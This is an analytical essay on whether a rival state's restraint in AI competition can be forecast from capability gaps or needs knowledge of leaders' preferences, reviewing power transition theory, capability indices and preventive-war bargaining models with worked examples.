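# Can a rival state's restraint in AI competition be predicted from relative capabilities, or must its leaders' preferences be known?

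## What restraint means and how a capability gap is measured

International relations scholars have studied for decades what happens when one great power catches up with another in wealth, arms or technology. Some rivals go to war at that point, some compete without fighting, and some hold back from steps they could easily take. Governments and analysts now ask whether the United States or China will hold back in artificial intelligence (AI) if the two are roughly level, or if one pulls ahead. One way to answer is to measure the gap between the two states and base a forecast on it. The other is to find out what the leaders on each side want and believe, which is much harder.

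Two rivalries from around 1900 show why the capability gap may not be enough to predict restraint. The United States and Germany both caught up with Britain, then the dominant state, but Britain went to war only with Germany, in 1914. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from Marine Corps University, attributes such differences to satisfaction, meaning how far a state's elite accepts the existing order and its own share in it. On this reading, the United States was satisfied and the challengers in the two World Wars were not. A forecaster in 1895 who knew only the size of the two gaps would have had little reason to expect different outcomes. Someone who trusts capabilities could still reply that the gaps looked alike only on a crude measure, since an ocean separated Britain from the United States and only the North Sea separated it from the German fleet.

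### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint is a state's decision not to take a hostile or competitive step that it could take. Luxembourg is not showing restraint when it doesn't invade France, because it lacks the means to invade. Calling a state restrained therefore requires a judgement about its capabilities, whatever one thinks about its preferences.

In AI competition a state can hold back in three ways, and they need separate names:

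- **Restraint from attack** means not using war or sabotage against a rival or its AI programme. A government whose cyber forces could wreck a rival's largest AI data centre, and which leaves the place running, shows this kind.
- **Restraint in development** means not building a capability, or building it more slowly, although the state could go faster. An example would be a government that has the chips and the electricity to train a stronger model this year but orders its laboratories to wait for safety tests.
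- **Restraint in use** means not exploiting a lead once the state has it. Suppose a government's AI system finds flaws in other countries' networks faster than those countries can repair them, and the government does not use the flaws to break in.

A state can show one kind of restraint without the others. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union showed very little restraint in development, building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but they showed a great deal of restraint from attack and never fought each other directly.

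Most of the theory and nearly all of the statistics in this field concern war or lesser armed confrontations. A typical data set lists pairs of states year by year and records whether one began a military confrontation with the other. Such data do not show whether a government slowed a weapons programme or declined to press an advantage. Even a perfect theory of war would therefore predict only restraint from attack. Predicting whether Beijing or Washington will slow its AI development requires a separate theory of racing.

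Two further terms connect the three kinds of restraint. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive strike, by contrast, answers an attack that the striker believes is about to come. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. If a government believes that a rival's AI programme is close to giving it such an advantage, it has a motive for preventive war or sabotage. If a state gained one, nobody outside could punish it for anything it did next. Its restraint in use would then depend on its leaders' preferences and on whatever checks exist at home. Knowing the capability gap would help outsiders judge what the state could do, but would give them almost no help in predicting whether it would hold back.

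### Turning power into a number

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as the ability of A to get B to do what B would otherwise not do. Measuring this requires knowing how B would have behaved without A. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict research, points out that this is almost impossible to observe between countries. So researchers count resources instead.

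The count they use most is the Composite Index of National Capability, which J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972 for the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to collect data on states and their conflicts since 1816. The current release, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs to 2022. The index combines six measures: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population.

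The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) explains how the score is calculated. For each year, researchers add up each ingredient across all states, then divide a state's amount by that total. An army of 300,000 in a world with 20 million soldiers gives a share of 0.015. They then average the state's six shares, weighting them equally. A state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 gets 0.186 ÷ 6 = 0.031, or about 3% of the world's material capabilities. A score of 1 would mean that a single state had all the world's soldiers, steel and people. The highest scores on record belong to the United States in 1945, according to *cow_nmc*, a help page for peacesciencer, a software package for conflict researchers.

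Researchers compare two states by dividing one score by the other. If the state above has a rival with a score of 0.036, the capability ratio is 0.031 ÷ 0.036 = 0.86, so the weaker state has 86% of the stronger one's capabilities. Researchers often code two states as being at parity when this ratio is at least 80%, as it is here. But the index averages only the components that have data. If the data behind the 0.076 share were missing, the same state would score 0.11 ÷ 5 = 0.022 and the ratio would fall to 0.61. The two states would no longer count as being at parity, even though neither one's capabilities had changed. Errors of this size do happen. A typo in Russia's military personnel figure for 2000 gave Russia a score of 0.11, which the Correlates of War Project later corrected to 0.05.

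Statisticians often take the logarithm of the ratio, so that equality gives zero and swapping the two states changes only the sign. In 2007 China scored about 0.199 on the index and the United States about 0.142. The logarithm is 0.33 from China's side and −0.33 from the American side. The 80% rule for parity corresponds to a band between −0.22 and 0.22, so by this measure China was too far ahead for the two countries to be at parity.

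Few analysts at the time would have agreed. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* blames the way the index rewards mass and neglects efficiency. By the same scores the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the late 1960s, some two decades before it collapsed, and China drew level with the United States in 2004. Economic output gives other answers again, and here the answer depends on how one converts the currencies. Figures from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, put China's economy in 2021 at 78% of the American one at market exchange rates, but 15% larger at purchasing power parity, a method that adjusts for what money buys in each country. The 80% rule then gives these results:

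| Yardstick | State ahead | Weaker state as a share of the stronger | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Index, 2007 | China | 72% | No |
| Output at market exchange rates, 2021 (Belfer Center) | United States | 78% | No, narrowly |
| Output at purchasing power parity, about 2021 (Belfer Center) | China | 87% | Yes |

A theory that parity brings danger may therefore predict danger under one measure of capabilities but not another, and the theory may not specify which to use. Specialists still disagree about how China's capabilities compare with those of the United States. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) describes a literature in which some hold that China has already overtaken the United States and others think this unlikely within the century. The paper adds another index and projects it under 29 scenarios. Lind (2024) finds a similar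 range of views, in which some scholars think American primacy endures, some see China as a peer, and others count several great powers.

*The Balance of Power and War*, by contrast, argues that the available measures correlate strongly, so swapping one for another should seldom change a study's results much. That is probably right for a study of thousands of pairs of states, most of them very unequal on all of these measures. But the choice of measure may still matter for a single pair close to the threshold.

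### What the index leaves out

In its documentation, the Correlates of War Project defines power as a nation's ability "to exercise and resist influence" and does not treat power as identical to material capabilities. The project aimed to capture the main components of material strength on which scholars agreed, not to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war.

The index omits several factors that bear on restraint. It leaves out geography because location describes the relation between two states, not a property of either. This is the North Sea problem again. It also leaves out the quality of political institutions, the legitimacy of the regime and the professional competence of the security elite, which the documentation treats as affecting how well a state uses its resources, not as resources themselves. Nuclear weapons and allies have no separate entries.

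The score does not include AI because the project chose indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as they do today, so that Prussia could be compared with modern India. That rule excludes any new technology. Steel makes up a sixth of the score, while advanced chips count only through military budgets and the electricity that data centres use. Two states could therefore have identical scores while one was years ahead in AI, or very different scores while level in AI. An analyst who wants to apply a parity theory to AI has to measure the AI gap separately (the discussion of the United States and China in 2026 covers its present size) and then decide how much an AI lead adds to power in general, without two centuries of data to check that decision against.

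### Explaining a past case and forecasting a new one

Historians and political scientists mostly explain outcomes they already know, while a forecaster can use only what is known beforehand. If researchers call the United States of 1900 "satisfied" because it did not fight Britain, they cannot then use its satisfaction to predict that it would not fight. Satisfaction is useful for prediction only when researchers code it from evidence that predates the outcome, such as alliances or official statements. The proper test is out-of-sample prediction, in which researchers apply a model to cases that were not used to build it, and the capability ratio has a poor record on that test.

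A factor can also be statistically significant but nearly useless for forecasting. *The Balance of Power and War* examines pairs of states from 1816 to 2014. In its first model, the stronger state in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation, and the result is highly significant. But the coefficient on the logged power ratio is only 0.084, so doubling a state's power relative to its rival raises the odds that it starts a confrontation in a given year by about 6%. Being neighbours multiplies those odds by more than 20. The predicted probability barely changes across the whole range of power ratios.

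The chapter then rearranges the data to test whether a pair of states fights at all, rather than which side starts the fight, and finds that unequal pairs fight less. The first result, on who starts fights, seems to support balance-of-power theory, which holds that parity keeps the peace because no state is strong enough to impose its will. The second seems to support power transition theory, which holds that parity is dangerous. The chapter presents the two results as contradictory and does not resolve them. They could both be true if unequal states rarely fight and the stronger side starts most of the fights that do occur. Each theory would then be right about one of its claims and wrong about another.

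Capability differences may also correlate with conflict without causing it. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, argues that the statistical link results from how, when and where states enter the international system. States appear in geographic clusters, and their capabilities change little afterwards. If so, parity may mark out pairs of states that were prone to quarrel anyway. It could then help a forecaster a little, but it would give a policymaker no reason to think that widening or closing the gap would alter the risk.

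### Wanting and believing

Analysts who look past capabilities also need to distinguish leaders' preferences from their beliefs. A preference is how leaders rank the possible outcomes, including the losses and risks they will accept. A belief is what they think is true. Suppose a government could sabotage a rival's AI data centre and does not. Its leaders may think the sabotage would work but refuse because they consider even a small risk of war worse than living with a stronger rival. Or they may be willing to run that risk but believe that the sabotage would fail, or that the rival's programme is years from anything dangerous.

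The cautious government and the sceptical one look the same from outside. But if intelligence analysts reported that the rival was months from a breakthrough, the sceptical government might strike while the cautious one still held back. Beliefs can change quickly, while preferences usually last longer and often change only when a new leader takes over. Leaders also act on the capability gap they perceive, which may differ from the gap in the data. Even a theory based on capabilities must therefore assume something about beliefs, usually that leaders see the gap more or less correctly.

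Scholars hold four competing views on how much a forecaster needs to know. Power transition theorists expect war to be most likely when a dissatisfied challenger, a rising great power that may contest the order, becomes as powerful as the dominant state. Preventive war theorists think the expected change in the capability gap matters more than its present size, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power and a declining one may prefer to fight early. Deterrence and race models start from what each side could gain or lose by moving first, and they differ on whether equal capabilities make rivals cautious or hasty. Proponents of the leader-centred view think the same gap can lead to war under some leaders and restraint under others, so a forecast that does not model what the leaders want and believe lacks its most important input.

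## Power transition theory: war when a dissatisfied challenger catches up

Of the four views, power transition theory relies most on the size of the capability gap to predict war. The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that peace lasts while one state is far ahead, rejecting the balance-of-power view that parity keeps the peace.

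### From hierarchy to war

Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, a few great powers just below it, and everyone else further down. The dominant state and its friends built the existing order and take most of the benefits. A great power that grew strong later had no part in making that arrangement. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler 1981, first published 1980) quotes a description of what such latecomers want: "a place to which they feel their increasing power entitles them". The dominant state is seldom willing to give them more than a small share of the benefits.

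In power transition theory, late industrialisers rise through domestic growth. In balance-of-power theory, by contrast, a state's own resources are more or less fixed, so it gains strength mainly by adding allies or detaching its rival's. Organski and his student Jacek Kugler thought this described the world before industrialisation. In their account, a state's power depends on how many people it has, how much they produce, and how well the government can draw on both. A large poor country could therefore become much more powerful, and once it industrialises it can grow quickly for decades while mature economies grow slowly. Around 1980 they placed India and Indonesia at the beginning of this process, China and Brazil in the middle, and the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union near the end. If they are right, forecasters can predict an overtaking long in advance, and the dominant state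 can do little to prevent it by changing alliances.

A dissatisfied challenger that is much weaker than the dominant state knows it would lose a war. Near parity, it has a real chance of winning. Organski and Kugler therefore expected the attacker to be a strong, dissatisfied state that is still weaker than the dominant one. The dominant state has little reason to start a war because it already has the order it wants. Balance-of-power theorists instead expect the stronger side to attack because it can.

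The theory's prediction of when war will start has changed more than the rest of it. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before overtaking the dominant state, but the tests in *The War Ledger* pointed to wars that began afterward. It is harder to see why a challenger that is already ahead would fight for a position that it is about to gain through growth alone. Later researchers have mostly treated the whole period around parity as dangerous, which fits more of the cases but gives forecasters a much less precise date.

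It is also unclear why a foreseeable shift in power should lead to war. If both governments can see the challenger growing, the dominant state could make gradual concessions that keep grievances too small to be worth fighting over. Nor does the theory clearly explain why equality should matter so much, since a foreseeable rise from 50% to 70% of the dominant state's power changes what each side can demand, just as a rise from 80% to 100% does. Organski answers that dominant states refuse to share, but this is an assumption about what their leaders want, and capability data don't imply it.

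### Where elites enter the theory

When a challenger is too weak to have any hope of winning a war, its peacefulness is little evidence of restraint. Its restraint is in question only at parity, when it could fight with some hope of success. Power transition theorists expect a satisfied state to show restraint at parity and a dissatisfied one to go to war, so the prediction depends on satisfaction.

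Satisfaction is a judgement, so two governments with the same share of world trade and the same seats in international institutions could disagree about their position, which one might think fair and the other insulting. A revolution or a change of leader could turn a satisfied state into a dissatisfied one within a year without changing the capability gap. Users of the theory therefore need to know the gap to tell when war becomes feasible, and something about elite preferences to tell whether the challenger will choose it.

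Organski and Kugler asked what would happen if leaders saw no threat in a shift of power and so chose not to fight. They thought changes in power could explain a critical part of why wars occur, but only part. They believed that neither estimates of power nor elites' eagerness to fight could account for a war alone, but hoped that the two together might make great-power wars predictable. However, most of the evidence that made the theory famous concerns only power.

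### The cases from 1860 to 1980

In a retrospective on the theory, published in 1989, Kugler and Organski sorted pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1980 by their relative power:

| Relative power of the pair | Cases | Cases with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| One state preponderant | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

Every major war in the table falls in the bottom row. Parity without overtaking looks as safe as preponderance, so the table supports only the claim that parity is dangerous when one state is overtaking the other. Even then, five overtakings did not lead to war, and a forecaster who knew only that an overtaking was under way would have predicted war no better than chance.

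With so few cases, even the 50% rate of war among overtakings is uncertain. If the ten overtakings were a random sample, five wars would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the true risk. The absence of war in the other ten cases is compatible with a risk from zero to about 31%, so the two ranges overlap.

If the five wars were distributed by chance, all five would fall in the bottom row about 1.6% of the time. There are 15,504 ways to choose which five of the twenty cases have wars, and 252 of them place all five among the ten overtakings. A probability that low would normally count as fairly strong evidence.

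The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and they are not. The unit is a pair of states in a given period, so a single large war can supply several cases. Germany fought both Britain and Russia in each World War, which already makes four pairs from two wars. Scholars usually count four major wars between great powers in these years: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two World Wars. The five cases therefore represent four separate wars at most, and perhaps only three. Here is how the chance result changes if each war counts once:

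| Separate wars | Probability that all fall among the overtakings by chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 23.7% |

The confidence interval also widens, to roughly 12% to 88%, if the ten overtakings carry only as much information as six independent ones, three of them with wars. The pattern still supports the theory, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the original figure.

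### A second test, with other data

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, saw very serious objections to Organski and Kugler's 1980 test procedure, and they repeated the analysis with a different procedure and a different measure of capabilities. They still found a link between overtaking and war, and they found it among all the major powers, whereas Organski and Kugler had found it only among the strongest contenders.

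In a later article, *Escalation to world war*, Houweling and Siccama (1992) divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most of them about twenty years long, and left out each World War after its opening year. They counted two states as equal if their capability shares differed by 20% or less.

| Relative power of the pair | Three or four strongest states: pairs | At war | All major powers: pairs | At war |
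|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 12 | 2 (17%) | 75 | 17 (23%) |
| Equal, no overtaking | 7 | 1 (14%) | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| Overtaking | 17 | 8 (47%) | 26 | 12 (46%) |

Among the strongest states, war broke out in 8 of the 17 pairs where one state overtook the other and in 3 of the 19 where neither did, so the risk was about three times as high with overtaking. Equality without overtaking made no visible difference in either group. The table therefore gives little support for treating the 80% threshold as a warning in itself, although one of its "equal" groups has only seven pairs.

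The warring pairs are again not independent. Judging by the states and dates that Houweling and Siccama list, the eleven warring pairs among the strongest powers come from five wars: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two World Wars and the Korean War. The World Wars supply six of the pairs. Seven of the eight periods contained an overtaking among the strongest states, and five of those seven had a war. The eighth, 1876 to 1895, had neither. If the five wars had fallen at random into five of the eight periods, that period would have had no war about 38% of the time. The test therefore gives some information about which pairs fight but very little about when a war will come, because overtakings were going on nearly all the time.

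Some of the coding also favours the theory. If a state joins the major powers with a higher score than another member, Houweling and Siccama count it as having overtaken that member. China joined in 1950, the year it entered the Korean War against the United States and Britain. Organski, by contrast, described a latecomer that slowly closes the gap and grows impatient.

The six entries for states that went through an overtaking and did not fight are more useful for studying restraint. Houweling and Siccama attribute the peace between Russia and France after 1815 to their membership in the Holy Alliance, and the restraint of the United States, the Soviet Union and China after 1966 to nuclear deterrence. Russia between 1856 and 1875 had just finished one war and then faced unrest at home. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers drew them from outside the theory after they knew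 the outcome. Organski and Kugler would reject the one about nuclear weapons, because in their view these weapons had not altered the structure of power on which international politics rests.

Houweling and Siccama also tested a rival predictor that uses capabilities alone. The political scientist Charles Doran had proposed that states go to war around turning points in their own power curve, such as a peak or the point when growth starts to slow. In Houweling and Siccama's data, 11 of the 20 cases with such a turning point had a war, and none of the 16 cases without one did. Turning points look like a better predictor than overtaking, although the two tests measure slightly different outcomes. Forecasters would find them hard to use, because nobody can be sure that a state's power has peaked until it has started to decline.

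### Measuring satisfaction before the war

Half of the overtakings in these tests ended peacefully, and satisfaction is supposed to predict which ones. Researchers can't directly observe what past elites thought, so they infer a state's view of the order from its behaviour, mainly using three proxies.

Researchers can measure a challenger's satisfaction by how closely its alliances match the dominant state's. They list each state's alliance ties with every other state and calculate how similar the two lists are. The information is public and dates from before any war, so it is suitable for forecasting. But two states can have similar lists because neither has many allies. Around 1900 the United States had none and Britain had very few, so the measure would have rated them as similar whatever their elites thought of each other.

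Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner's *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996) treats extraordinary growth in military spending as a sign that a state is committed to changing the status quo. This proxy probably comes closer to real intentions, because arms are expensive. But a state may also arm because it is afraid or because its generals have won a budget fight. The proxy is useless for predicting restraint in AI development, since an analyst who codes a state as dissatisfied because it is racing cannot then use its dissatisfaction to predict that it will race.

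If a state regularly votes with the dominant state in the United Nations General Assembly, researchers can take this as a sign that it accepts the international order. The voting records begin in 1946, and the People's Republic of China has held China's seat only since 1971. The strongest powers have not fought a war with each other since the records began, so nobody can check whether the votes would have predicted one.

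Researchers may be tempted to skip the proxies and reason in a circle, as with the "satisfied" United States of 1900. Even careful historical work can make this mistake, because governments announce their grievances most loudly once the fighting has started. Houweling and Siccama warned that what people are fighting for usually becomes clear only during the war, and in 1992 they knew of no study of what states said about their position during a transition.

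Houweling and Siccama argue that both World Wars spread so far because power had become unusually dispersed, which left no state able to contain a local fight. In 1875 Britain and Russia had warned Bismarck, the German chancellor, against moving on France, but in July 1914 Britain waited to see what would happen. However, they think Germany moved from Bismarck's acceptance of the status quo to his successors' expansionism because of developments inside Germany and its relations with particular rivals, not because power was dispersed.

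Lemke's *Regions of War and Peace* (2002) addresses the shortage of cases in another way, by treating regions such as South America and the Middle East as smaller pyramids, each with its own local dominant state. Lemke found that parity and dissatisfaction also accompanied war within these regions, though Africa fit the pattern less well. This approach provides far more pairs of states for testing the theory, but it does not solve the measurement problem, because Lemke needed the same kinds of proxy for the smaller states.

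### Objections from the historical record

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject nearly every step of the theory. They find that almost no state has ever been strong enough to arrange the international system to suit itself for long. Power transitions are very rare, seldom come from different rates of economic growth, and are mostly peaceful. Wars more often cause transitions than result from them. When rising and dominant powers do fight, neither side is mainly trying to defend or revise the international order.

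Defenders of the theory have a good answer to the point that most transitions are peaceful. Both camps can agree on that, since nine of the seventeen overtakings among the strongest states in Houweling and Siccama's data passed without war. But a forecaster needs to know whether overtakings carry a higher risk of war, and 47% against 16% otherwise is a large difference, if the numbers can be trusted. The camps probably disagree about how rare transitions are partly because they define them differently. Seventeen overtakings among the top three or four states in 160 years is not rare, but few of them involved the leadership of the whole system.

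The evidence is mixed on whether overtaking leads to war or war leads to overtaking. The periods that Houweling and Siccama used for the World Wars end in 1914 and 1939, so Germany's overtaking came before the fighting. For the Franco-Prussian and Korean wars, the overtaking and the war only had to fall within the same twenty years, so the war could have come first. Defenders of the theory can also cite the "phoenix factor", Organski and Kugler's finding that defeated states made up their losses in less than two decades and that all the combatants ended up about where they would have been without a war. If that is right, wars disrupt the long-run trend in states' relative power only temporarily.

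I think the claim about hegemony is more damaging than its defenders acknowledge. Organski's explanation depends on there being a state that runs the world, although the two statistical tests don't, because they compare pairs of strong states. If no state ever built an order for its own benefit, it is unclear what the challenger is dissatisfied with, and the correlation between overtaking and war no longer has the mechanism that was supposed to explain it.

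Lebow finds that in wars since 1648, rising, great and dominant powers have fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain, and he concludes that his data provide no support for power transition theory. A defender of the theory might reply that Organski had something close to standing in mind, since his latecomers want a place that matches their power. They would still disagree about what causes the desire for standing. If growth in power reliably produces it, the capability gap is a useful guide for forecasters, but if only some leaders of growing states care about standing, forecasters have to study the leaders.

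### Allison's sixteen cases and Chan's critique

Most people outside the field know the idea from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. In *Destined for War* (2017), he examined sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war. He named the pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

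Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries gives a rate of 75%, well above the rate in either of the statistical tests. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 93%, but more of the uncertainty comes from the choice of rivalries, because historians are more likely to remember the ones that ended in war. If Allison had missed eight peaceful cases, the rate would drop to 50%. He also has no separate measure of satisfaction, so his count can't show why four of the sixteen pairs avoided war.

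Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, attacks both Allison and power transition theory in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020). *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) lays out the dispute in a set of reviews of the book, with a reply from Chan. Chan disputes Allison's reading of Thucydides and his selection and interpretation of cases, and thinks the argument leaves too little room for choice and accident. Allison's defence is that he never claimed war was inevitable and argues that creative statecraft can avert it. Chong suspects that Chan and Allison agree on this point.

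Chan's more basic complaint about power transition theory is that its users draw the lines between parity and dominance, and between "status quo" and "revisionist" states, more or less arbitrarily. They tend to assume that rising states want to overturn the order and that established ones want to keep it. Chan thinks the evidence that China wants to overturn it is inconclusive, and that the United States under Donald Trump was by far the more revisionist of the two. If a dominant state can be the dissatisfied one, Organski's prediction about who attacks no longer follows from how states rank in power.

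Chan also worries that the theory could help bring about the conflict it predicts. If officials in Washington believe transitions are dangerous, they may treat a rising China as a threat, and Beijing may respond in kind. A forecaster would then take the conflict as confirmation of the theory, even though leaders' belief in the theory was part of the cause.

Two of the reviewers, Tadeusz Kugler and J. Patrick Rhamey, defend the theory and object that Chan overlooks much of the recent research, including the work on political capacity, which is a government's ability to mobilise its country's resources. Kugler also resents the pairing with Allison, whom he accuses of rebranding almost seventy years of research. This is a fair point about the sixteen cases, because they are Allison's and their weaknesses do not count against Organski. Their defence is weaker on satisfaction, which the theory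 relies on to separate peaceful overtakings from violent ones. DiCicco and colleagues report that even Rhamey concedes that researchers have not fully resolved how to measure it.

### Artificial intelligence as a source of growth

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a conceptual preprint posted on 6 August that had not been peer reviewed, argues that scholars tend to treat AI as a separate capability or a matter for particular sectors. It proposes treating AI as a technology that acts on the theory's three sources of power (demographic, economic and political) and so changes how fast each state's capabilities grow.

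Suppose a challenger has four times the dominant state's population and a fifth of its output per head, and the two governments are equally good at mobilising resources. The challenger then has 4 × 0.20 = 80% of the dominant state's power, just enough for parity. If AI raises output per head by 15% in the dominant state and by 5% in the challenger, the ratio falls to 0.80 × 1.05 ÷ 1.15 = 0.73, below the threshold for parity. If the gains are reversed, the ratio rises to 0.88. AI could also make up for a shortage of workers in an ageing country or help a government collect taxes, and either would change the ratio.

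Under this approach, a better AI model adds little to a country's power until it changes what the country produces or what its government can mobilise. That may be right for an ordinary general-purpose technology, which takes years to spread through an economy, but it would miss a sudden military advantage, such as a cyber capability that one state has and the other can't defend against. Organski's theory describes slow growth over decades, so someone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage within a few years would need a different theory.

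Satisfaction would still need its own measure, and AI policy can also affect it. If the dominant state stops selling advanced chips to the challenger, it may slow the challenger's growth and delay parity, but it also gives the challenger's leaders a new reason to think that the international order works against them. According to the theory, delaying parity makes war less likely, while greater dissatisfaction makes it more likely. Power transition theorists have no agreed way to weigh the two effects.

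## The preventive war account: the expected change in the gap matters more than its size

Power transition theorists mostly expect the rising state to attack, while preventive war theorists expect the declining state to do so. In their view, a declining state may attack while it is still far ahead if it thinks its position will soon be much worse.

### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 40. An explanation of war between rational leaders has to identify what stops them from agreeing on such a split. It isn't enough that no world government forbids war, or that both sides expected to gain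 from fighting, because an even split would still have been better for both.

Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is that leaders have private information about their own strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to bluff about both, so a state may demand more than the other side will accept. Fearon observes that leaders in a crisis very often revise their view of the other side's willingness to fight, but he knew of no clear case in which a leader concluded from an adversary's tough bargaining that its army must be stronger than expected.

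Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but found this explanation less compelling. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the deaths and expense of fighting, but the loser might not honour the draw.

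Powell also thinks scholars have relied too much on private information to explain war. In the 1930s Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted, and it made larger and larger concessions to find out. It became more willing to fight as it became surer of his aims, so better knowledge of a rival's preferences can make war more likely. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, Britain would have learned which concessions would keep the peace.

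### A promise that the rising state cannot keep

A rising state has an incentive to avoid war while it is weak, so it might promise the declining state a generous share of future benefits. Once it is strong, it will want to renegotiate, and nobody can stop it. The declining state foresees this and may fight while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not expect an attack.

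In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would support Slav nationalism in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

In Fearon's model, preventive war can occur without greed or misunderstanding. The two governments know each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. The best reason for a forecaster to put capabilities ahead of intentions is that a moderate rising state cannot commit to restraint in using the power it gains any better than an ambitious one can.

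### The condition for war

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly revenue from a disputed region. If they fight a war, the winner permanently takes the whole benefit from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 in every later period. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value leaders place today on a benefit of 1 in the next period. The whole stream of benefits is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). War also has one-off costs, cD for the declining state and cR for the rising one.

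If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − cD

If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the current period. From the next period on, the rising state could fight and expect p2/(1 − d) − cR, so it will never settle for less than that. The declining state can count on no more than the remainder, discounted by one period. Its best credible deal is therefore worth:

1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) + cR]

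It fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

**d·p2 − p1 > (1 − d)(cD + d·cR)**

This is Powell's general condition for bargaining to break down, applied to one permanent shift and one-off costs. The left side measures how much the rising state's prospects are about to improve, and the right side measures what the two states save by not fighting.

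Suppose d is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10, and the two states are level today, so p1 is 0.5.

| Rising state's later chance of winning (p2) | War cost to each state | Declining state's value of fighting now | Its best credible deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.15 | War |
| 0.70 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.60 | Peace |

With the small shift, peace holds even if war has no costs, but with the larger shift it holds only if war costs each state more than about 0.68, or 7% of everything in dispute.

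The capability gap today is the same in all three cases, so a forecaster who knew only that gap could not tell them apart. A forecaster who also knew the expected shift could identify the first case as peaceful, but would need to know the costs to tell the second from the third. Those costs depend partly on how leaders value them. A leader who fears losing office over deaths, or who simply minds them more, will give the same number of deaths more weight.

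Patience matters too, and it is also a preference. If d rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the third case ends in war, because 0.165 is greater than 0.0975. Leaders who care more about the distant future give more weight to a permanent loss of position and less to harm that they suffer only once.

The starting gap makes little difference. If costs are 0.5, war occurs whether the rising state's chances increase from 0.1 to 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 0.7. The left side of the condition is largest for the first of these shifts (0.17, against 0.13 for the last), when the declining state is still far ahead.

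### Speed, bargaining and lasting damage

The model predicts preventive war only when the shift is fast. If the rising state's chances go from 0.5 to 0.7 in four steps of 0.05, one per period, the left side of the condition is negative at every step and the declining state never has a reason to fight. Economic growth usually changes relative power over decades, so the preventive war account predicts peace in many of the transitions that power transition theorists consider dangerous. Britain's acceptance of American growth around 1900 fits this prediction well, but German growth was also spread over decades, and Britain and Germany still went to war in 1914. The account is better suited to shifts that come from a new weapon or a rapid military build-up.

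The result also depends on who sets the terms of a deal. The condition above assumes that the declining state could get the best deal the rising state can credibly offer. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand in each period and keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. War then follows if d·p2 − p1 exceeds cD(1 − d)². In the third case, these values are 0.13 and 0.01, so the outcome changes from peace to war. With these numbers, the declining state would hold back only if its own war costs were above 4, or 40% of everything in dispute. A forecaster would need to know how the two governments are likely to bargain, which no index of capabilities measures.

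One-off costs may not describe a very destructive war well. In Powell's main model, war instead permanently destroys a fixed share of the benefits. If leaders are very patient, war then occurs only if the chance of winning shifts by more than the share destroyed divided by the share that survives. If war destroys 10% of the benefits, the shift must exceed about 11 percentage points. If it destroys 25%, the shift must exceed about 33 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Two nuclear powers should therefore almost never fight a preventive war, unless the declining power's leaders believe they can keep it limited.

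A rising state can also avoid an attack by limiting its growth. Fearon notes that it may have an incentive to give away or restrict the sources of its new strength. In the second case above, if the rising state could hold its later chance of winning to 0.66 instead of 0.70, the declining state's best deal would be worth 4.51, just above the 4.50 it expects from fighting. The rising state would still get 5.49 from peace, compared with 4.50 from war.

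The model therefore predicts that even a rising state that wants as much power as possible will show some restraint in development. However, its rival must be able to see this restraint and trust that it will last, so ways of signalling it matter.

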